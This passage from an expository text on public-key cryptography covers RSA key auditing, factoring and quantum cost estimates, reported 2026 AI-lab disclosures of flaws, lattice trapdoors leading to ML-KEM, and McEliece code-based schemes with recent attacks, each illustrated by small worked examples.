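where M is the product of the first several dozen primes. The form guarantees that p has no small factors, which saves time. But M is nearly as large as p, so k has few bits, and the remainder can only be a power of 65,537. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) explained how to exploit this in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. Don Coppersmith had shown in the 1990s that anyone who knows about half the bits of p can quickly find the rest. The attackers replaced M with a smaller divisor that still supplied enough information, guessed the power, and ran Coppersmith's method on each guess. They estimated that this would take at most 97 processor-days for a 1,024-bit key and 141 processor-years for a 2,048-bit key, which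 many processors could share. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw.

Outsiders can spot these keys without breaking them. Modulo 11, every power of 65,537 is 1 or 10, so p, q and N must be too. Modulo 37, they can only be 1, 10 or 26. These two tests rule out about 59 in every 60 ordinary keys, and tests with more small primes make a false positive extremely unlikely.

Someone auditing a public key can therefore:

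- check that N is long enough, is not prime, and has no small factors
- check that e is odd and greater than 1
- run some steps of Fermat's method
- run the ROCA test
- look for common divisors with a large collection of other keys.

A key can pass all of these tests and still be predictable. In 2008 the Debian project disclosed that a bug had limited its version of Linux to generating fewer than 33,000 different keys of each type and size on a given kind of processor. Each key looked normal on its own, so auditors could recognise one only by comparing it with a list of them all.

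### Checking that the key defines a permutation

RSA with two different primes p and q is a permutation exactly when e has no factor in common with p − 1 or q − 1. With N = 61 × 53 = 3233, e = 3 fails because 3 divides p − 1 = 60. The messages 1, 1538 and 2121 all encrypt to 1.

For ordinary encryption, this mostly hurts the key's owner, who cannot tell which message the sender meant. It also matters to anyone who relies on each number having only one root. Suppose a lottery operator commits to a public key and takes the winning number from the root of a published value. If that value has three roots, the operator can choose among three winning numbers.

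Outsiders cannot directly check that e and (p − 1)(q − 1) have no common factor greater than 1, because they do not know p − 1 or q − 1. They could require e to be a prime larger than N. Such a prime cannot divide (p − 1)(q − 1), which is smaller than N, but it makes the public operation over a hundred times slower than with e = 65,537.

They can instead ask the owner for the e-th roots of random numbers. If e is prime and divides p − 1 or q − 1, the key is bad, and at most about one number in e has a root. With e = 65,537, the owner of a bad key could answer eight random challenges with probability less than 2⁻¹²⁸. With e = 3, the same assurance would take 81 challenges.

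The owner should not answer challenges a stranger has freely chosen, since a supposedly random number could be someone else's ciphertext. In *Efficient Noninteractive Certification of RSA Moduli and Beyond* (2019), Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues generate the challenges by hashing the public key, so the owner can publish the roots once and anyone can check them. They also ask for N-th roots to show that N has no repeated prime factor, because a repeated prime would make some of its multiples collide.

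### The cost of factoring

In February 2020 a team led by researchers in France and the United States factored RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 digits, or 829 bits. The factorization took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines, and was still the record in 2025. The team used the number field sieve, the fastest published method for numbers of this kind. The usual formula for the method's running time implies that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take roughly a hundred billion times as much work.

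A quantum computer would use Shor's algorithm, which finds how often the powers of a number repeat modulo N. The powers of 3 modulo 3233 repeat every 260 steps. Halfway through that cycle, 3¹³⁰ is 794, the same square root of 1 that we used earlier to find the factors.

Estimates of the quantum computer needed to factor a 2,048-bit number have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would need 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, assuming that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, using error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits. Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to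 2027* that machines able to break existing encryption are not yet available.

### The December 2026 disclosures

These estimates cover only published attacks, so they exclude the flaws announced in December 2026, whose details have not been published. On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect classified systems, told operators of those systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

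Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their findings. They said the flaws were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices, and that they were not publishing their methods. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

NIST (2026), which sets US civilian standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum algorithms after assessing the results Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers and not the undisclosed findings. Users have the companies' own assurance about the undisclosed findings.

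No official has said whether RSA is affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, wrote the most detailed public analysis, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He inferred that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve systems replace multiplication modulo a prime with an operation on the points of a curve. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is why such short keys seemed safe.

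Valsorda's argument rests on the guidance that the NSA published with its announcement. The agency told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. That covers P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The list also includes EdDSA signatures, which commonly use another 256-bit curve, and pairing-based systems, most of which use groups of about that size. It does not include RSA. For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA or P-384. Valsorda also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

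A possible innocent explanation for the list is that the NSA was only telling operators to follow existing rules. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency did not say these algorithms were broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, dates the older list of approved algorithms to 2015, so the exclusion of P-256 was not new.

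Later reports support Valsorda, although they rely on unnamed sources. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness in a real system. On 8 December, Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relayed a New York Times report that the flaw was in elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI had reproduced it in November.

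The evidence that RSA is safe is weaker. Wang, citing the Financial Times, says the discovery does not affect RSA, but Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, included RSA in his warning. Prince may just have been advising caution about everything that needs replacing. Valsorda recommends RSA only as a stopgap, because attacks improve and quantum computers would break it too.

His first priority is to replace 256-bit curves in key exchange, since anyone recording traffic today could decrypt it later. Many systems can do this with a hybrid that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker must break both. Replacing signatures takes longer, because a system stays vulnerable while it accepts any old keys. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January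 2027.

Outsiders may find it harder to learn about further attacks. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work, and that the NSA might require security clearances and ask to see any findings first. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

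## Building a trapdoor from lattices

RSA and Rabin's function both fail if someone can factor N, which a large quantum computer could do. Lattices provide a trapdoor that doesn't rely on factoring. A lattice is a regular grid of points. A basis is a set of vectors, none of them redundant, that generates the grid. Every lattice point is a sum of whole-number multiples of these vectors.

The vectors (7, 0) and (0, 3) generate all points whose first coordinate is a multiple of 7 and whose second is a multiple of 3. The vectors (14, 9) and (21, 15) generate the same points. Anyone can get from the first pair to the second, since (14, 9) = 2 × (7, 0) + 3 × (0, 3) and (21, 15) = 3 × (7, 0) + 5 × (0, 3). But the vectors in the first pair are short and perpendicular, while those in the second are long and less than three degrees apart.

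In 1997, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi's *Public-Key Cryptosystems from Lattice Reduction Problems* proposed that a user publish a bad basis for a lattice and keep a good basis for the same lattice secret as the trapdoor. Their scheme, GGH, relies on the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point.

### A worked example

Suppose the secret basis is (7, 0), (0, 3), the public basis is (14, 9), (21, 15), and the message is (3, −7).

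1. The sender computes the lattice point 3 × (14, 9) − 7 × (21, 15) = (−105, −78).
2. The sender adds a small random error, here (1, −1), and sends (−104, −79).
3. The receiver divides −104 by 7 and −79 by 3, which gives −14.86 and −26.33, and rounds to −15 and −26. The nearest lattice point is therefore −15 × (7, 0) − 26 × (0, 3) = (−105, −78).
4. The receiver rewrites this point in terms of the public basis, which gives (3, −7).

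An eavesdropper can try the same method with the public basis. The point (−104, −79) is 4.71 × (14, 9) − 8.10 × (21, 15), and rounding the coefficients gives (5, −8), which is the wrong message. The corresponding lattice point, (−98, −75), is about 7.2 away from the ciphertext, while the right one is 1.4 away.

The results differ because the error, (1, −1), has larger coefficients in the public basis than in the secret one. In the secret basis, it is one seventh of the first vector minus one third of the second, and both fractions round to zero. In the public basis, it is 1.71 times the first vector minus 1.10 times the second. Those coefficients round to 2 and −1, which is the difference between (5, −8) and (3, −7). Rounding works if and only if every coefficient of the error rounds to zero.

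In two dimensions, the eavesdropper can easily find the good basis. Subtracting (14, 9) from (21, 15) gives (7, 6). Subtracting twice (7, 6) from (14, 9) gives (0, −3), and adding twice (0, −3) to (7, 6) gives (7, 0). Nobody has published an efficient way to do this in hundreds of dimensions. The standard fast method, LLL, only guarantees an approximation that gets exponentially worse as the dimension grows, although it usually does much better in practice. Goldreich and colleagues estimated from their own experiments that attacks would become intractable at around 300 dimensions.

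### Why GGH failed

GGH had no proof of security, and its errors were too regular, since each coordinate was either +3 or −3. Nguyen's *Cryptanalysis of the Goldreich-Goldwasser-Halevi Cryptosystem from Crypto '97* (1999) showed that adding 3 to every coordinate of a ciphertext turns these errors into 6 or 0, which both vanish modulo 6. This leaves a system of linear equations for the message modulo 6, which has at most 12 solutions for about 98% of random matrices.

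The same trick works on the example above, where the errors are +1 or −1 and the modulus is 2. Adding 1 to each coordinate of (−104, −79) gives (−103, −78), which is (1, 0) modulo 2. The public vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 1) modulo 2, and only their sum gives (1, 0), so both parts of the message must be odd.

This leak also makes the rest of the message easier to find. The attacker subtracts the known part and divides by 6, which leaves another closest vector problem in the same lattice but with errors of ½ instead of 3. Nguyen used this to solve four of the five challenges the designers had posted online, in dimensions 200 to 350, and recovered an eighth of the message in dimension 400. He suggested repairs but estimated that a repaired scheme would need impractically large keys. Goldreich (2003) acknowledged in a note on *Public-Key Cryptosystems from Lattice Reduction Problems* that the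 scheme's security had never been rigorously tied to any known conjecture.

GGH signatures leaked the trapdoor. To sign a message, the signer hashed it to a point and used the secret basis to round that point to a nearby lattice point. In the example, the gap between the two points always falls inside a rectangle 7 wide and 3 high. Anyone who plots enough of these gaps can see the rectangle and read off the secret basis. In 2006 Phong Nguyen and Oded Regev showed how to do this in high dimensions.

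### Learning with errors

Later schemes use a problem with better evidence behind it. In the learning with errors problem (LWE), which Regev introduced in 2005, an attacker has to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. For example, suppose that each of these equations, modulo 17, is off by at most 1:

- 2a + 7b ≈ 8
- 11a + 4b ≈ 1
- 3a + 2b ≈ 3
- a + 9b ≈ 14

The only solution is a = 3, b = 5. Treating the first two equations as exact gives a = 9, b = 1, which misses the third by 8. The attacker can instead try every combination of errors in the first two equations, which takes at most nine attempts. With 500 unknowns there would be 3⁵⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10²³⁸.

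LWE is a form of the closest vector problem. The possible exact right-hand sides, together with all vectors that differ from them by multiples of 17 in each coordinate, form a four-dimensional lattice. The given values (8, 1, 3, 14) are a point near that lattice.

The evidence that LWE is hard covers the random instances that cryptographers use. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that for certain lattice problems, random instances are as hard to solve as the worst ones. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in every lattice. So if this approximation is hard for quantum computers in even one family of lattices, solving random LWE instances is hard for them too.

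This is still an assumption, and a stronger one than P ≠ NP. The guarantee concerns fairly loose approximations, and Nguyen noted that even approximations to within a factor of roughly √n, where n is the lattice's dimension, are unlikely to be as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

### Hiding a short basis in a random lattice

This guarantee applies only if the public numbers look random. GGH's public basis did not, because its maker started from a secret basis and scrambled it. Ajtai found a way to generate almost perfectly random numbers together with a secret.

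A single row of numbers modulo 17 illustrates the idea. The maker picks 5, 12 and 6 at random, and secretly picks the signs +, − and +. Since 5 − 12 + 6 = −1, the maker adds 1 to the list and publishes 5, 12, 6, 1. Only the maker knows in advance that 5 − 12 + 6 + 1 = 0. In real schemes each number becomes a column of hundreds of numbers, and the same signs have to work in every row, so outsiders cannot feasibly find them.

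The whole-number combinations that give zero modulo 17 form a lattice, and (1, −1, 1, 1) is a short vector in it. In 1999 Ajtai extended the method to produce a full basis of short vectors. Anyone who holds this basis can solve LWE. Combining the LWE values according to one of its vectors cancels the unknowns and leaves a sum of a few small errors. A full basis gives as many sums as there are errors, so the holder can solve for every error exactly and then find the unknowns.

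### Signing without revealing the basis

Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan (2008), in *How to Use a Short Basis*, gave Ajtai's method its first application. They also fixed the leak in GGH signatures by having the signer choose a nearby lattice point at random, instead of always rounding. The probability of choosing a point at distance d from the target is proportional to

exp(−πd²/s²),

where s sets how widely the choices spread. In the earlier example, with s = 10 and a target of (−104, −79), the signer would choose (−105, −78) about five times as often as (−98, −75).

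Over many signatures, the gaps form a round cloud instead of a rectangle. The cloud depends on s but not on the directions of the secret vectors. The signer produces it by handling the basis vectors one at a time, rounding each coefficient up or down at random, with nearer values more likely. This works if s is somewhat larger than the longest basis vector, measured after removing from each vector the part that lies along earlier ones. Someone with only a bad basis can run the same procedure, but their cloud is so wide that the verifier would reject almost all of its points as too far from the target.

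The proof that signatures reveal nothing relies on two ways to produce a target paired with a nearby lattice point. The signer starts with a target and uses the trapdoor to find a lattice point near it. Anyone else can start with a lattice point, add a random error from the same bell-shaped distribution, and call the result the target. The two methods give almost identical distributions of pairs. If the hash behaves like a random oracle, an attacker who collects signatures on hashed messages therefore gets only data they could have simulated themselves.

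The signer must not give two different signatures for the same target. Both would be lattice points close to the target, so their difference would be a short lattice vector. With enough such vectors, an attacker could build a short basis. Rabin signatures carry a similar risk, and in both schemes the signer can avoid it by always returning the same signature for a given target.

Gentry and colleagues also used the trapdoor for identity-based encryption, in which any string, such as an email address, can serve as a public key. An authority uses a master trapdoor to compute the matching private key, the same way it would sign the address. Senders do not have to look up keys, but the authority can read everyone's messages.

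### The gadget trapdoor

Ajtai's method was slow and produced very large keys. In *Trapdoors for Lattices* (2011), Micciancio and Peikert replaced it with a simpler method. They start with a fixed public list called the gadget, for which LWE is easy, and hide it among random numbers.

With one unknown s and modulus 16, the gadget is 1, 2, 4, 8. Given rough values of s, 2s, 4s and 8s modulo 16, anyone can find s. The value of 8s is 0 if s is even and 8 if it is odd, so a rough value is enough to find the last binary digit of s. The value of 4s then gives the next digit, and so on.

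To hide the gadget, the key's maker picks 5 and 9 at random, then chooses four more numbers so that short, secret combinations give 1, 2, 4 and 8 modulo 16:

- 5 + 9 + 3 = 17 ≡ 1
- −5 + 9 + 14 = 18 ≡ 2
- 5 + 15 = 20 ≡ 4
- −5 + 13 = 8

The public key is 5, 9, 3, 14, 15, 13. A sender whose secret is s = 11 multiplies each number by 11, adds an error of −1, 0 or 1, reduces the result modulo 16, and sends 8, 2, 1, 11, 5, 14.

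The trapdoor holder applies the secret combinations to these values:

- 8 + 2 + 1 = 11
- −8 + 2 + 11 = 5
- 8 + 5 = 13
- −8 + 14 = 6

These are approximately s, 2s, 4s and 8s. 8s must be 0 or 8, and 6 is closer to 8, so s is odd. For odd s, 4s is 4 or 12, and 13 is closer to 12, so s is 3, 7, 11 or 15. Then 2s must be 6 or 14, and 5 is closer to 6, so s is 3 or 11. The first value is 11, so s is 11. The method works because each combination adds up only two or three errors. Longer combinations would accumulate too much error to recover s.

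An outsider could solve this toy version by trying all 16 values of s. In the real version, s is a list of hundreds of unknowns and the public key is a matrix

A = [Ā | G − ĀR],

where Ā is random, G is the gadget and R is a secret matrix of small numbers. If Ā has enough columns, A is almost uniformly random, so Regev's guarantee applies. Making the key takes little more than one matrix multiplication. For signatures at about the same level of security, Micciancio and Peikert estimated that their method cut the public key from about 780 megabytes to 11.5. Cryptographers have since used trapdoors of this kind to let an ordinary computer check a quantum one.

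### How ML-KEM differs

The post-quantum standard ML-KEM relies on a form of LWE but does not invert a trapdoor function. As Micciancio and Peikert point out, basic public-key encryption from lattices never needed such a strong trapdoor. A version with one number in each position, modulo 97, works as follows:

1. **Keys.** The receiver picks a random 23, a small secret 3 and an error of 1, and publishes 23 and 23 × 3 + 1 = 70.
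2. **Encrypt.** To send the bit 1, the sender picks a small number 2 and errors −1 and 1. The ciphertext is 23 × 2 − 1 = 45 and 70 × 2 + 1 + 48 = 189 ≡ 92. The 48 is about half of 97 and stands for the bit 1. To send 0, the sender leaves it out.
3. **Decrypt.** The receiver computes 92 − 3 × 45 = −43 ≡ 54. This is closer to 48 than to 0 (or 97), so the bit is 1.

Both parts of the ciphertext contain 23 times the sender's 2, so the receiver can cancel it, leaving 48 plus a few small errors. Decryption recovers the bit without finding the sender's 2 or the errors, whereas inverting a trapdoor function would mean finding all of them. ML-KEM adds its variant of the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks.

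ML-KEM saves space by using structured lattices. A generic 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 independent entries, but in ML-KEM the first row of each 256 × 256 block determines the rest. Each later row shifts the previous row one place to the right and moves the last number to the front with its sign changed. With four numbers, the row (a, b, c, d) is followed by (−d, a, b, c). Each row of a block has n entries, where n is called the degree and is 256 in ML-KEM. The full matrix has k blocks along each side, where k is called the rank and is 2 in ML-KEM-512, the smallest version. Lattices built from such blocks are called module lattices.

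Structure in a lattice can help attackers. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering. Other researchers had shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found such a symmetry. However, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the best practical attacks on ML-KEM ignore its structure.

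### The November 2026 attack

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that exploits the structure of module lattices. The news had leaked that day through a hash posted by Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been told about the work. He had hashed the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, Michael DeBono recovered the title by using AI models to guess plausible ones. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

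The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. CIRG is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n) for any fixed rank. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

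The attack is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that breaking ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, but still too many to carry out.

A new attack can be slower than the old one at every practical size and still matter. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(10 log₂ n).

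| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2²⁵⁶⁰ |

Someone using n = 256 is no worse off, because an attacker would still choose the old attack. But the user can no longer count on the very large gains in security once expected from increasing n.

ML-KEM's stronger versions keep n at 256 and increase the rank instead. The new algorithm's cost also rises steeply with rank, so how much the algorithm matters may depend on whether anyone can reduce that cost, as Scott Aaronson wrote in an update quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

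The result still lowers confidence, because nobody has a proof that these problems are hard. Part of the case for ML-KEM was that years of research had found no serious way to exploit its structure with a quantum computer. Now there is one, at least for very large n, and CIRG expects it to improve soon. Nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computing resources needed for an attack at standard sizes. Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still counts ML-KEM among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

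Asymptotic results have misled defenders too. In 1997 Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork published an encryption scheme with a proof that breaking it would mean solving a lattice problem in the worst case. Nguyen and Jacques Stern then showed that any version small enough to use was insecure.

Experts disagree about how much risk was acceptable in using structured lattices. Before the paper was released, Aaronson wrote that he had asked in 2022 why the standards did not use generic lattices and accept larger keys, and had never heard a fully convincing answer. CIRG recommends continuing to adopt the current standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken scheme can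 be replaced quickly. Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to expose their data than this attack is.

Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which CIRG called "meaningful evidence" for their post-quantum security. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attackers tried harder, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

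## Building a trapdoor from error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes give a trapdoor that depends on neither factoring nor lattices. Such a code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors introduced by a noisy channel. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed a scheme in which the sender deliberately adds errors to the encoded message, and only the holder of the trapdoor can remove them.

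### Correcting one error

The Hamming code turns four bits a, b, c, d into seven by adding three check bits:

- a + b + d
- a + c + d
- b + c + d

All sums here are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The message 1000 becomes 1000110. Suppose the last bit flips and the receiver gets 1000111. The receiver recomputes the checks and finds that only the third fails. An error in bit a would make the first two checks fail, an error in bit b the first and third, an error in bit c the last two, and an error in bit d all three. An error in a check bit makes only that check fail. The seven patterns are all different, so the receiver can locate any single error, which here is in the last bit. Two errors would produce the same pattern as a single error in some third position, and the receiver would "correct" the wrong bit.

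A generator matrix describes the whole code. Its rows are the encodings of 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, which are 1000110, 0100101, 0010011 and 0001111. To encode any other message, the sender adds the rows that correspond to the positions of the message's 1s.

### McEliece's scheme

The key's owner disguises this matrix in two steps. First, the owner replaces the rows with the sums of rows 1 + 2 + 4, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 + 4 and 1 + 2, chosen so that the owner can undo the mixing. Then the owner shuffles the columns, moving columns 1–7 to positions 2, 4, 7, 1, 3, 6 and 5. The public key is the resulting matrix, with rows 1111000, 1100100, 1001101 and 0101110. The trapdoor is the original code and the two steps.

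To send 1101:

1. The sender adds the first, second and fourth public rows, which gives 0110010.
2. The sender flips one bit at random, here the fifth, and sends 0110110.
3. The receiver undoes the shuffle and gets 1000111.
4. The receiver corrects the last bit, as above, and reads off 1000.
5. The original first row is the sum of the first, second and fourth mixed rows, so the message is 1101.

An eavesdropper can read this message without the trapdoor by guessing which bits are undamaged. In the third column of the public key, only the first row has a 1, so the third ciphertext bit gives the first message bit, 1. The seventh column similarly gives the third message bit, 0. The first ciphertext bit is the sum of the first three message bits, so the second message bit is 1. The second ciphertext bit then gives the last message bit, 1. If one of these four ciphertext bits had been damaged,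 encoding the recovered message would have given a result that differed from the ciphertext in more than one place, and the eavesdropper would have tried another four. A random choice of four of the seven positions avoids the error with probability 3/7.

This method, information-set decoding, is the basis of the best general attacks on codes of any size. According to Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995), McEliece suggested a code that turns 524 bits into 1,024 and corrects 50 errors. An eavesdropper then has to find 524 positions that contain no errors, and a random choice succeeds about once in 10¹⁶ tries. Refinements have made the attack faster, and in 2008 Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters used one to break a ciphertext of this size.

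The modern version of the scheme is Classic McEliece. Its smallest parameter set uses 3,488 bits and 64 errors. *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2⁶¹⁰ operations* (Classic McEliece Team, 2026) estimates that information-set decoding at this size takes about 2¹⁵⁰ bit operations.

### Niederreiter's version

In 1986 Harald Niederreiter proposed using the error pattern as the message. The owner publishes a disguised version of the checks instead of the generator matrix. The sender picks an error pattern and sends only the list of checks that would fail because of it. With the undisguised Hamming code, an error in the seventh position would give 001. Anyone who can correct errors can recover the pattern from the failed checks.

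Breaking Niederreiter's version is as hard as breaking McEliece's, but its ciphertext is shorter. At the smallest modern size, it has 768 bits instead of 3,488. Classic McEliece uses Niederreiter's version and hashes the error pattern to get a key for a symmetric cipher. Decoding recovers the sender's entire input, so Niederreiter's version is a true trapdoor function, unlike ML-KEM.

Like RSA, the plain scheme is open to an attack that uses the receiver's error messages. Suppose the decoder corrects up to 50 errors and the attacker flips one bit of a McEliece ciphertext that already has 50. Decryption works if that bit was an error, since 49 remain, and fails otherwise, since there are now 51. The attacker can find every error by trying each bit in turn, which takes at most 1,024 queries. Classic McEliece prevents this by encrypting the recovered error pattern again and comparing the result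 with the ciphertext. If they differ, it returns a random-looking key instead of an error message.

### Two separate assumptions

The usual argument for McEliece's security combines two assumptions, which course slides from FUN MOOC, a French online teaching platform, list separately:

- **Decoding is hard.** Given a random matrix and a codeword with errors added, nobody can efficiently find the errors.
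- **The disguised code looks random.** Nobody can efficiently tell a public key from a random matrix of the same size.

If both assumptions are true, the scheme is secure. An algorithm that decoded messages under real public keys but failed on random matrices could be used to tell the two apart.

Decades of work on algorithms like information-set decoding support the decoding assumption, since none of these algorithms comes close to being efficient. Whether the disguised-code assumption holds depends on which code the owner hides. It can also fail without breaking the scheme, because an attacker who can recognise a disguised code may still be unable to decode it. The Classic McEliece Team therefore assumes only that McEliece's original function is one-way, not that public keys look random.

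### Codes that were easy to recognise

Niederreiter suggested using generalised Reed–Solomon codes. Each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at a set of secret points, with each value multiplied by a secret factor. In 1992 Vladimir Sidelnikov and Sergey Shestakov showed how to recover the points and factors from the public key.

The disguise hides little from a simple test, which multiplies pairs of codewords position by position. If the code is built from polynomials with 10 coefficients, the polynomials have degree at most 9, so their products have degree at most 18 and 19 coefficients describe each one. For a random code of the same dimension and sufficient length, describing each product would normally take 55 numbers. Mixing the rows and shuffling the columns does not change either count.

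McEliece had chosen binary Goppa codes. Each is built by taking a Reed–Solomon code over a larger set of numbers, such as one with 1,024 elements, and keeping only the codewords made entirely of 0s and 1s. This removes most of the visible structure but still allows fast decoding. The owner also chooses a secret polynomial, from about 10¹⁴⁹ possibilities at the size McEliece proposed in 1978.

A Goppa code is still a poor choice if it corrects too few errors. The CFS signature scheme of 2001 treats a hash as a list of failed checks, and the signer must find the matching error pattern. If the code corrects 9 errors, only about one hash in 9! = 362,880 has a match, so the signer rehashes with a counter until one does. Correcting many more errors would make signing too slow. CFS codes therefore have very few check bits, for example 144 out of 65,536 (about 0.2%), compared with between 20% and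 27% in Classic McEliece. Having so few check bits makes the code's structure easier to detect. Bardet, Lemoine and Tillich (2026) broke the scheme with a polynomial-time attack.

### The 2026 attacks on Goppa codes

Goppa codes with plenty of check bits have resisted practical attacks for nearly fifty years, but the case for their security weakened in 2026. Randriambololona (2024) found a way to distinguish Classic McEliece's codes from random ones in less than exponential time. Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues went further in *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (2026), recovering the secret keys of some small codes.

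The Classic McEliece Team replied that the new attack could take as many as 2⁶¹⁰ operations on Classic McEliece's smallest parameters, far more than information-set decoding. The largest demonstration of the attack had taken almost 18 hours on a small code, while ordinary decoding software could read a message encrypted with that code in 0.17 seconds.

That reply does not work against an attack from August. Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, use the fact that the columns of a disguised Goppa matrix lie on a hidden curve. The attacker sets one column of the public key aside, finds equations that fit all the others, and tests them on the missing column. A similar test works for points in a plane. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16) fit only one quadratic curve, y = x². A sixth point at (5, 25) fits it too,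 which would be unlikely for a random point.

*A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) estimates that the attack takes 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ bit operations, depending on the parameters, compared with 2¹⁵¹ to 2²⁸⁷ for information-set decoding. The running time is n^O(log n), as in Anthropic's lattice attack, but this attack runs on ordinary computers and beats older methods at the sizes people use. It would also need at least 13 exabytes of storage. The attack only recognises a Goppa code, so it doesn't contradict any claim the Classic McEliece Team has made, but the disguised-code assumption is no longer safe to rely on for these keys.

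Other researchers soon tried to turn the test into a key-recovery attack, which would break the scheme itself. Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, estimates that this would take 2⁹⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ bit operations. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, gives higher estimates, about 2¹²⁷ to 2¹⁴⁵, but each is still below the security level intended for its parameter set. Saarinen's smallest estimate for working memory is about 350 terabytes, which a large data centre could supply.

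Both estimates assume, without proof, that the attack's equations determine the key. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, found that in Vedenev's first version, each extra column beyond a certain point adds only one new equation instead of thousands, which would push the work factor for the largest parameters above 2¹⁵⁰⁰. Vedenev revised the attack in October and says the objection no longer applies. The revised attack has recovered keys for small codes, including two previously unsolved challenges, but nobody has run it at full size.

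The estimates also leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which could be most of the work in an attack of this kind. The number of operations alone is not reassuring, though, since the world's Bitcoin miners together perform more than 2¹⁰¹ bit operations a year.

Saarinen (2026) reports in *HOVER* that a large language model found the main shortcut in a separate key-recovery attack, which solved five challenges but does not threaten full-size keys.

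### The price in bytes

At the smallest modern size, the public key is a matrix of 768 checks on 3,488 bits. The owner can rearrange it so that 768 of the columns form an identity matrix, which need not be stored. The remaining 768 × 2,720 bits take up 261,120 bytes.

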